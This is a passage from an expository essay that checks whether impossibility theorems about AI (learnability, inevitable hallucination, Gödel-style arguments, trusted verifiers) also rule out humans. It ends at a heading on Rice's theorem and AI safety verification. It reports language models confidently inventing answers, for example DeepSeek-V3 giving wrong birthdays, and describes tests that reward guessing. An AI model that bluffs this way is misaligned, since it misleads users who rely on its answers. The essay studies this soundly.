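Van Rooij and colleagues claim that *finding* a program that behaves like a person is infeasible. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and their result allows every step of it to be fast. This gives them a good answer to the simplest objection based on humans, which is that people think, so thinking must be feasible. A thinking adult is therefore not a counterexample. Testing their claim against the human case requires a process that produces a thinking adult.

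Children learn to act like the people around them by watching what those people do in various situations. Their examples are far fewer and messier than Dr. Ingenia's. If it were infeasible to learn human behavior from examples even slightly better than chance, no child could learn to talk or learn table manners.

Children don't learn everything from data, because their genes give them a head start. But the theorem still covers them, since it allows any method, and a head start is part of a method. (Genes can't account for everything children know either, since a baby adopted from Peru into a Japanese family grows up speaking Japanese.) The theorem is also about how the difficulty grows as *n* increases, so strictly speaking, a single case of fixed size, such as one child, can't refute it. However, van Rooij and colleagues apply it to situations of "real-world, human-level complexity", and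 children learn to handle those.

Evolution is harder to classify because it didn't learn human behaviour from examples; there were no humans to supply them. But an engineer who may use any method may also ignore the data, so a blind search that ends in a human-like mind would count as a solution. Evolution produced human minds through such a search, without any of the help that the engineer gets.

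Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma. If a physical process on Earth produced people, and producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Few experts believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The second option is not quite absurd, because observers would exist only on planets where the unlikely event happened. Still, it is easier to conclude that producing human-like minds was never intractable than to accept such an unlikely event for the sake of the theorem. This argument works only for people who think that humans are entirely physical. It also assumes that an ordinary computer could simulate the relevant physics without an enormous slowdown.

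*Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay by Gyges, makes a similar comparison, likening the theorem to a creationist argument. Some creationists count the possible proteins, observe that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. But evolution mostly modifies parts that already work, rather than drawing new ones at random. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. By Gyges's account, van Rooij and colleagues put the number of possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation at about 10²⁷⁰. No system could search through that many, but it wouldn't need to, since almost all of them are gibberish. The comparison is slightly unfair because the proof doesn't work by counting situations, but both arguments leave out the structure that makes the search easier.

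### A working machine as the counterexample

If an impossibility argument also seems to rule out humans, its defenders can always say that people are special. Perhaps brains do something that computers can't, or perhaps human minds arose through luck that no engineer can count on. Such claims are hard to refute, and a few may be true.

An image classifier can't be special in this way, because it is a program that a computer produced from examples, which is what the argument is about. So a working machine, when one is available, is a better counterexample than a person for showing that a *proof* is broken. Guerzhoy's objection holds whatever one thinks about consciousness, souls or the origin of life.

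The ImageNet example shows that the Ingenia proof fails, but the machine in it does an easier task, so human-level intelligence could still be unlearnable for some other reason. Children are better evidence on whether it can be learned, because they reach human-level intelligence.

Some machines come closer to doing both jobs. Gyges mentions the autocorrect on a phone, which predicts what people mean to type and is right far more often than chance. Language models learn from human writing and can continue a conversation on almost any subject. The theorem, as its authors read it, rules out anything slightly better than chance, so these systems can count against it without matching people in every respect.

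### What is left of the theorem, and what a repair would need

The mathematics does show that, if the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems are right, no fast method can learn every rule that a small, fast program could follow, even with perfect data and a guarantee that the program exists. People share this limit, and no child could be relied on to work out Hirahara's scrambled secrets. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable in this sense.

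The theorem also depends heavily on the size limit *K*. Hirahara notes that it is easy to find *some* rule that fits the hard examples, using Gaussian elimination (the school method for solving simultaneous equations), but hard to tell whether a much smaller program would do. The rule found this way takes about as many bits to write down as a single situation, so an engineer with a modest amount of extra memory could learn these particular labels. Other rules would remain out of reach. If modern cryptography is secure, some are unlearnable however large the program may be. The hard cases need a number of examples roughly proportional to the size of the program, not the astronomical number that van Rooij and colleagues suggest. They are hard because the computation takes too long.

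Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human-level intelligence, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. But a proof that machines can't learn it would need at least two things that this one lacks. One is a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that the hard cases occur in it, which cognitive science is nowhere near providing.

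The proof also needs an account of inductive bias, because a method might happen to favour the right rules for human behaviour, much as some neural networks suit photographs. The proof can't simply claim that every method fails. If a program that behaves like a person exists, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then so does a "method" that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method down. A repaired proof would therefore have to be about which methods people can actually find, and complexity theory alone doesn't settle that.

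## The theorems that language models must hallucinate

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word "hallucinations" for cases where a language model confidently gives an answer that isn't true. Lawyers once paid a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research full of court cases that a model had made up. If mathematics guaranteed that language models will always hallucinate, nobody could build an AI that reliably tells people the truth, which is part of what people want from an aligned AI.

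Most versions of the claim that language models must hallucinate rest on two theorems. One uses diagonalisation, the method of Turing's proof, and applies to every model that a computer can run. The other is statistical and applies to models that predict text well.

### A truth that contradicts every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that always finishes and gives one response to each prompt. They assume a "ground truth", a function that gives the only correct response to each prompt. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one prompt wrong.

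Their proof starts with a list of models, in which each stage of a model's training has its own entry. Suppose the prompts are questions whose answers are whole numbers. The corner of the table might look like this, with two possible truths at the bottom:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 12 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **9** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 10 | **2** |
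| Truth A | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Truth B | 5 | 13 | 9 |

Truth A is the diagonal construction from Turing's proof, with one added to each number on the diagonal. It is computable because you can find the answer to question 50, for example, by running model 50 on question 50 and adding one.

Truth A guarantees only one mistake per model, but Truth B makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. Truth B's answer to question n is one more than the largest answer given by any model up to model n, so model 3, for example, is wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

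The construction works for any set of models that a program can list, and Xu and colleagues point out that all current language models belong to such a set. It also works for a single model, so for every model there is some computable truth that it gets wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

This conclusion doesn't follow for ordinary facts. The truths in the table depend on the models' answers, but Paris was the capital of France before language models existed. Xu and colleagues write that a model that answers unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world", but the proof doesn't show that ours is such a world for questions about capitals or drug doses.

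Their definition of hallucination is also very broad, since it covers any wrong output. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length made from two letters. For strings of 100 letters, the list has about 10³⁰ entries. A model that runs out of time has hallucinated by this definition, though it hasn't made anything up. No real model can complete this list, so a model that has to attempt every task can't avoid some errors.

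### Putting a person on the list

Nobody can write out 10³⁰ strings by hand either. If human answering is computable, we can add a person to the table as model 4, and the same construction gives a truth that the person gets wrong infinitely often. This assumes a person who answers infinitely many questions, which no real person does. If human answering isn't computable, adding one to each of the person's answers still defines a truth that the person gets wrong, though that truth may not be computable.

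People are still useful sources of information. Patients ask pharmacists about doses, even though any pharmacist would get some answers wrong on some possible list of questions. We can infer little about errors on the questions people actually ask from the fact that some error is unavoidable.

In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues extend the diagonal argument to models that choose their responses partly at random. They illustrate it with a prompt that asks a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. A person asked for a sentence they cannot utter would fail too. Another prompt, which illustrates the limits of memory, asks for a paragraph from page 78 of *1984* word for word, which hardly anyone could supply.

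Xu and colleagues also conclude that nobody can use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without aids such as databases, guardrails and human control. By the same reasoning, no surgeon or pilot could make such decisions unaided. Airlines do give pilots checklists and co-pilots, but because they know what kinds of mistakes pilots make and how often. The advice may be just as sensible for language models, but it needs the same kind of evidence.

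Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't cover a model that gets information about the truth from somewhere other than its training examples. Wang and colleagues call looking things up an "absolute" escape. Their proof assumes a source that is always right, so a model that copies from it never errs, but real sources contain errors. In their experiment, a model that looked up its answers scored about 98.6%, but only 76.5% when 15% of the data was noise. People can also look things up in a library, and they too can be misled by books that are wrong.

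### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

An infinite number of errors sounds worse than it is. Suppose the chance that a prompt has *n* characters is 2⁻ⁿ, and a model gets every prompt of up to 40 characters right and every longer prompt wrong. It errs on infinitely many prompts, but the chance of meeting one is

2⁻⁴¹ + 2⁻⁴² + 2⁻⁴³ + … = 2⁻⁴⁰,

which is less than one in a trillion. With a billion prompts a day, the model would make a mistake about once every three years.

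Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a model's chance of hallucinating can in principle be made as small as one likes. For any fixed prompt probabilities, a suitable training method will almost certainly achieve this if it has enough error-free examples, even when the truth isn't computable. The diagonal theorem still applies to the resulting model, which still makes infinitely many errors. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where engineers routinely accept a method that fails on a huge number of possible messages because those messages hardly ever occur.

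The method in their proof, however, memorises the answers to short prompts and returns an empty response to everything else. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible prompts of 40 characters, so nobody could collect enough examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, and they show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about language. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, since a learner that has no built-in assumptions about patterns can only memorise.

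Their result therefore shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent, but it gives no reason to think that real models rarely err. How often they err depends on the training data and on what training rewards.

### Why good predictors make things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, the paper calls a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

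Their theorem builds on an estimation method that goes back to Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the notebook only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often new text will state a fact that isn't in the training data.

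If 20% of the facts stated in real text are missing from the training data, a model that only repeated facts from that data would be badly calibrated. To be calibrated, the model has to produce new statements about 20% of the time. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for many kinds of fact nearly all the plausible new statements are false. So about 20% of its statements will be false, even if the training data contained no errors.

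The exact bound has some correction terms. With *n* training examples, and with 99% probability, the rate of hallucination is at least

share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*.

Kalai and Vempala's example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Suppose there are a million such posts, half of them state facts that appear nowhere else, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.49. Roughly half of the lunches that this model describes never happened. (The bound also assumes that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the average one.)

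*Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is whatever the source of the training documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, so even a true statement can count as a hallucination.

The theorem doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times, or about matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the most notorious hallucinations, because references usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They also write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because further training can reduce hallucination, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

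### People can decline to answer

The original theorem had no prompts and no way for a model to answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds both. Suppose a model trains on a billion questions and answers about birthdays, and 20% of them concern a birthday that appears only once. The paper's bound then implies that a calibrated model gives false answers at least 19% of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated method that gives false answers no more than about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact.

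Examples of "I don't know" in the training data don't solve the problem, because they show what the writers didn't know. Someone who writes that Mia's birthday is 4 January usually knows Mia. A model that imitates such writers will name dates about as often as they do, but without their knowledge of the people involved.

A person would also make things up if they had to answer questions about strangers' birthdays as readily as the strangers' friends do. But real people can say they don't know. They can also be perfectly calibrated forecasters, giving each date a chance of about 1 in 365, without ever naming a date. The theorem applies only to someone whose statements have to match the frequencies in other people's text.

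Machines can avoid hallucinating in the same way. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that consists of a database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums like 3 + 8, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and it isn't calibrated in the sense of the theorem. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that all language models must hallucinate.

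### Exams that reward bluffing

Companies train base models further before release, partly to reduce hallucination, but the released models still make things up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating because developers choose and tune them by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

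Students bluff in exams for the same reason. But people spend most of their lives outside exams, where inventing a friend's birthday leads to embarrassment. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when a model is more than 75% sure. The model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing.

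User preferences probably give models an incentive to guess, as test scores do. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, mentions experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. If companies train models to please such users, better tests won't be enough to stop the guessing.

### What "I don't know" costs

A system that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, but it is useless. Replies in 2026 to the inevitability theorems have therefore turned to how much a system can still answer if it must avoid errors.

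Imamura shows that even a system that may abstain has a limit. The system must correctly identify the programs that print "yes" when given their own text as input and those that print "no", but it may abstain on all other programs. No program that always finishes can do this, because Turing's trick still works. A programmer can write a program that runs the system on its input, prints "no" if the system answers "yes", and prints "yes" if the system answers "no" or abstains. When this program gets its own text as input, the system either gives the wrong answer about it or abstains where it had to answer. Logicians call the "yes" and "no" sets of programs computably inseparable.

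Imamura gives the example of statements that can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic and statements that can be disproved from them. A program could search through all possible proofs and report any proof or disproof it finds, but it would never stop on a statement that has neither, so the difficulty is knowing when to give up. Mathematicians face the same limit, since someone who abandons a conjecture after ten years may have been close to a proof. Imamura presents the theorem as a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often deployed systems hallucinate.

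On everyday questions, abstaining has a different drawback. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

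In one simulation, a well-calibrated model got 75 of every 100 questions right. To cut its errors from 25 to 5, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, leaving 36. The share it must withhold depends on discrimination, which can be measured as the chance that a model is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. This chance was 71% for the simulated model. At 85%, the top of the usual range in published studies of factual questions, the model would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share falls below 5% only when the chance is at least 95%.

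Tests on real models suggest that a less ambitious target can be cheaper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. They then added a simple check: the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Their published scores imply these results, as percentages of all questions:

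| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about one in seven of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers and two-thirds of its errors. That seems worthwhile for most purposes, but the check lowers every model's score on a test that counts only right answers. No model got its errors down to 5%.

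### Whether people know better what they don't know

People also state falsehoods with confidence. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". About 40% of the time, people recalled hearing a word that fitted the theme but wasn't on the list, such as "sleep". People are also often too sure of their general knowledge. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to answer questions with ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer fell outside the range 426 times out of 1,000, when it should have done so about 20 times.

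The models in the table have a similar weakness. The question included the scoring rules, which were equivalent to losing three points for each wrong answer. Without the check, all four models still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

These experiments are too different to rank people against models. But people seem good at noticing that they have never come across something. For example, SimpleQA includes a question about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Most people would have no idea and would say so. A typical person would probably get far fewer SimpleQA questions right than any of the four models, but also far fewer wrong. People seem worse at noticing that something they remember is false.

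Newer models know more, but they aren't necessarily better at recognising what they don't know. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and that leading models without access to tools still hallucinate. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of questions right on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. OpenAI has since released newer models.

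Models may already have some of the missing ability. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small open models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. The models' internal activity distinguished these questions from answerable ones well above chance, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of them. Parts of the network that favour answering tended to act early, and parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program that read this activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

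This is encouraging, but detecting that a question has no answer differs from detecting that a stored fact is wrong. Yona and colleagues suspect that models often lack the information needed for the second task, so that no amount of training could elicit it.

They suggest that models should express doubt more often, instead of either answering flatly or not answering. People do this all the time, as when a doctor offers a diagnosis as a guess until the test results arrive. A hedged answer still gives the listener the information, along with a reason to check it, provided the model hedges only when its confidence is low. Hedging wouldn't help with errors made with high confidence, just as it wouldn't help someone who distinctly but wrongly remembers hearing the word "sleep".

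## Gödel-style arguments that people can do what machines cannot

The human test assumes that people are among the systems an impossibility theorem covers. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose denied this for Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They argued that it limits every machine but not people, because people can recognise truths that a machine can't prove. If they are right, no AI can do everything a human mind can, and a theorem about machines may not apply to people.

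### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system S that includes simple arithmetic, a statement about whole numbers that amounts to "S does not prove this statement". If S proved the statement, S could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts the statement, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it doesn't prove the statement, and the statement is true. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and logicians call the statement the Gödel sentence of S. His second theorem is that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency.

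Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine works by fixed rules from fixed starting assumptions, so the arithmetic it can prove is the arithmetic that some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't prove the Gödel sentence of that system.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
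4. So the person can do something that the machine can't.
5. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

A builder could add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would create a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which an opponent has to name one machine and Lucas finds its weak point. He didn't claim that minds are better than machines overall. He expected people to build machines that copy any one piece of human behaviour, but never a machine that copies all of it.

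Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found the new one much more interesting, although most critics had ignored it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* follows Chalmers's summary of it:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of Penrose's mathematical reasoning.
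2. Penrose knows that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to true conclusions. So he knows that F is sound, and that it stays sound if he adds the assumption "I am F". Call the enlarged system F′.
3. So Penrose knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But F′ can prove whatever Penrose can work out on the assumption that he is F, which includes that sentence.
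6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures Penrose's reasoning.

Penrose went on to infer that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain, and that explaining it will take new physics.

### Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent

Gödel's theorem shows only that the Gödel sentence of S is true if S is consistent, and any reasonably strong S can prove that conditional too. A person who claims to know that the sentence is true, which S cannot prove, therefore has to know that S is consistent. That claim may be reasonable for a small system that logicians understand well, but Lucas and Penrose need it to hold for whatever system might describe a human mind.

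Even expert reasoners make serious mistakes. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine each published a system of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such machines, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement.

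Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. Penrose similarly set aside the errors that mathematicians can correct and relied only on what they find unassailably true. These replies show that people try to be consistent, but not that they are consistent or could know it. Chalmers considers the second step of Penrose's argument the weakest, and argues that believing in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself.

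The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised another difficulty. The system describing a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand, in which case nobody could write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. But even with the sentence written down, someone would still have to know that the system is consistent to see that the sentence is true.

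Machines can correct themselves too. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that accepts some unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas objects that it might accept the opposite of a Gödel sentence by mistake. The machine can avoid this by accepting every statement of the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check the property for each number, until a counterexample turns up. Gödel sentences and Goldbach's conjecture both have this form. Such a machine would accept the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, as Lucas does, and would eventually withdraw any false statement of this form. It would still get some more complicated statements wrong, but nobody has shown that people would do better on those.

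Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that no human can ever solve. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly believed the first, but the theorem doesn't exclude the second.

AI systems now produce major proofs that computers check. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This shows that a program, with some human guidance, can find a proof that had long eluded mathematicians. It doesn't refute Penrose, who claims that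 no single system captures everything mathematicians can know. A proof in Lean follows fixed rules from fixed axioms, and Gödel's theorem never prevented machines from finding such proofs. But anyone who believed Penrose because deep mathematics seemed to need a human kind of insight now has less reason to.

### Turing's reply to the "mathematical objection"

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already answered an argument like this one. He imagined asking a machine whether a second machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The questioner can choose the second machine so that the first either answers wrongly or never answers. The "mathematical objection" is that this proves machines have a weakness that human minds lack.

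Turing replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human mind has no such limits. This reply is an early form of the human test. He admitted that people feel superior when a machine gets a question wrong, but thought they "too often give wrong answers" themselves to make much of it. He also pointed out that defeating one machine doesn't mean defeating them all, since another might answer the same question correctly.

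Lucas had a fair answer to the last point. Anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean one particular machine, so he only has to defeat the one they name. However, this doesn't answer Turing's main point, because Lucas still assumes that nobody could catch him out in the same way.

C. Whiteley, who replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), thought that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" couldn't settle the issue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Whiteley's example of a sentence that limits Lucas in the way a Gödel sentence limits a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, he can't assert it, and it is true. Everybody else can assert it without contradiction, and a computer can print it. If one such sentence were enough to show that people surpass a machine, this one would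 show that the computer surpasses Lucas.

### A program that a trusted system cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's and Turing's ideas for a more limited purpose. They don't claim that minds aren't machines. They consider AI systems that may answer "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
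- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* at a task if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. One of the tasks is program verification, where the system has to determine whether a given program always stops. Call the system A, and suppose for simplicity that A always finishes and doesn't use randomness. Here is a program that contains A:

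```
program G:
    run A on G
    if A answers "stops":
        repeat forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answers "stops", G runs forever and A is wrong. So if A is accurate, it never gives that answer, and G stops. "Runs forever" would also be wrong, so A has to answer "don't know". Turing's program D led to a contradiction because the checker had to answer "stops" or "runs forever" for every program. A can abstain, so it can exist, but it can't determine whether G stops.

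People who trust A can solve it by assuming that A is accurate, since the reasoning in the previous paragraph then proves that G stops. A can't give the same answer without making it false. To also cover systems that use randomness or never finish on some inputs, the full proof has the program check a step-by-step record of A's work instead of running A.

Panigrahy and Sharan show that the gap remains even when the question is only whether a program stops within T steps. For any T, there is a program that people who trust A can quickly prove won't stop in that time, but A can't give this answer unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. The proof takes only a few lines even if T is a trillion. The gap also remains under a looser standard of accuracy. If A always finishes and any probability it gives is right to within 25 percentage points, there is still a program that stops with a probability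 of at least 99% and on which A always abstains.

But the people's advantage is smaller than it sounds. Their proof starts from the assumption that A is accurate, and if they are wrong about that, G may run forever. (For the simple version of G, they don't even need trust. Anyone can run A on G, see the answer "don't know" and conclude that G stops.)

### A trusted person in the system's place

Suppose that Petra, an expert on machines, is never wrong, and that her colleagues trust her completely. She is allowed to say "I don't know". A technician builds a machine that telephones her and plays a recorded question, "Will this machine ever stop?" If Petra answers "yes", the machine runs forever. If she gives any other answer, it stops.

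Petra can't correctly answer "yes" or "no", so she has to say "I don't know". Her colleagues know the machine will stop, because they know she is never wrong. Petra can work this out too, but if she says so on the telephone, the machine will run forever. So by the paper's definition, Petra doesn't have human-level reasoning, although she is human and a better reasoner than any real person.

The difference therefore comes from being outside the system that the question is about. Lucas himself wrote that people see the truth of a Gödel sentence by "standing outside the system", but a machine can do this too. If programmers give a second AI system the assumption that A is accurate, it can prove in the same few lines that G stops. If they give it the assumption that Petra is never wrong, it can also prove that Petra's machine stops. So it solves one instance that A can't and another that Petra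 can't.

The definition of human-level reasoning also requires more than any individual can do, since it compares one system with everything that any human can prove. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with an analogy to chess: if most players could easily solve some position that an AI couldn't, the AI would lack part of human ability. But G is built around A's own answers, whereas a chess position is the same for every player. A fair comparison would give each person a problem built around their own answers, and everyone would then fail at least one.

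The theorem therefore limits people as well as machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior overall, and they describe the result as a worst case that leaves a vast number of interesting problems solvable. Developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but another program built around that version would defeat it.

This problem may still matter in practice. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs may come to call the general-purpose AI systems that judge them. A company that used an AI system to approve software shouldn't rely on it to judge programs whose behaviour depends on its verdict. Companies already apply a similar rule to people when they don't let accountants audit their own books. An outside checker can handle these cases, although it will have blind spots of its own.

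### Consistent reasoning and human-like error

Lucas used mathematical logic to distinguish people from machines. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) use it in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* to argue that "human-like intelligence in AI necessarily comes with human-like fallibility". Consistent reasoning here means answering a problem correctly however it is worded. For example, people can tell that Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, whichever name comes first in the question.

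In one of their problems, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments. The first delivers 1/10 per second and the second delivers 1/2. The quickest plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. Changing the rates gives other problems of the same kind. If the rates are equal, every split between the treatments is equally quick.

If each problem is always worded the same way, there is a specialised AI that never gets one wrong. But a question can also specify a number, such as a rate, with a computer program that prints better and better approximations to it, and many different programs describe the same number. Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI that accepts all these descriptions and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

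The questions the AI fails on use its own code. Roughly, the program for one of the rates prints 1/2 while it works out which plan the AI will recommend. It then adjusts the rate very slightly so that a different plan is quickest. The mistake would hardly matter to a patient, because the two rates are almost equal. In the programming language MATLAB, such a question need only be about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program.

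A person who always answered would have the same problem, since Petra would also be wrong if the program for the rate depended on her recommendation. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and point out that people cope by trying for a while and then giving up. They show that an AI can do the same. Given a time limit, it either produces a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem that has only one right answer, and it always abstains when the two rates are exactly equal.

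Their claim about human-level AI is harder to accept. They argue that an AI that could pass for a person would have to accept questions of any length and wording. Their evidence is that a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of zeros ending in a one, however long the string was. But that question is unusually easy for its length. If asked about a dose defined by a million lines of code, most people would immediately say "I don't know", and an AI that imitated them well would too.

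Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that such an AI can't be "almost sure" of its answers. They prove that no checker, even one that uses randomness, can beat a coin toss on *every* one of these questions. That result is compatible with being right 99.9% of the time on the arithmetic people actually ask about.

### A limit that outsiders share

The December 2025 paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* describes AI systems as limited "in ways similar to humans". It uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, in which the unprovable truths have the form "every program that prints this string is more than *n* bits long".

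Suppose that *n* is a million, and that a reliable checker much shorter than a million bits could confirm such a statement about some string. A short program could then search through all strings and all possible proofs until the checker confirmed one, and print that string. Besides the checker, the program would need only some search code and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. It would therefore be shorter than a million bits, and the statement would be false. So the checker never confirms any such statement, even though such a statement is true of almost every string of two million bits.

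Reasoning about the checker from outside doesn't help here. People who trust it know that it will never confirm such a statement, but they can't infer from this which strings make the statement true. Someone could toss a coin two million times and be almost certain that no short program prints the result, but a computer with a source of random numbers could be just as certain. Although the paper doesn't prove that people share the limit, it is hard to see how a person could do better.

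## Rice's theorem and the claim that safety cannot be verified

Turing's theorem is about whether programs stop, but people who worry about AI want to know whether it will do harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can answer that kind of question for every program either. Some writers conclude from this that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe, or keep one under control.

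### A program that does harm if it finishes

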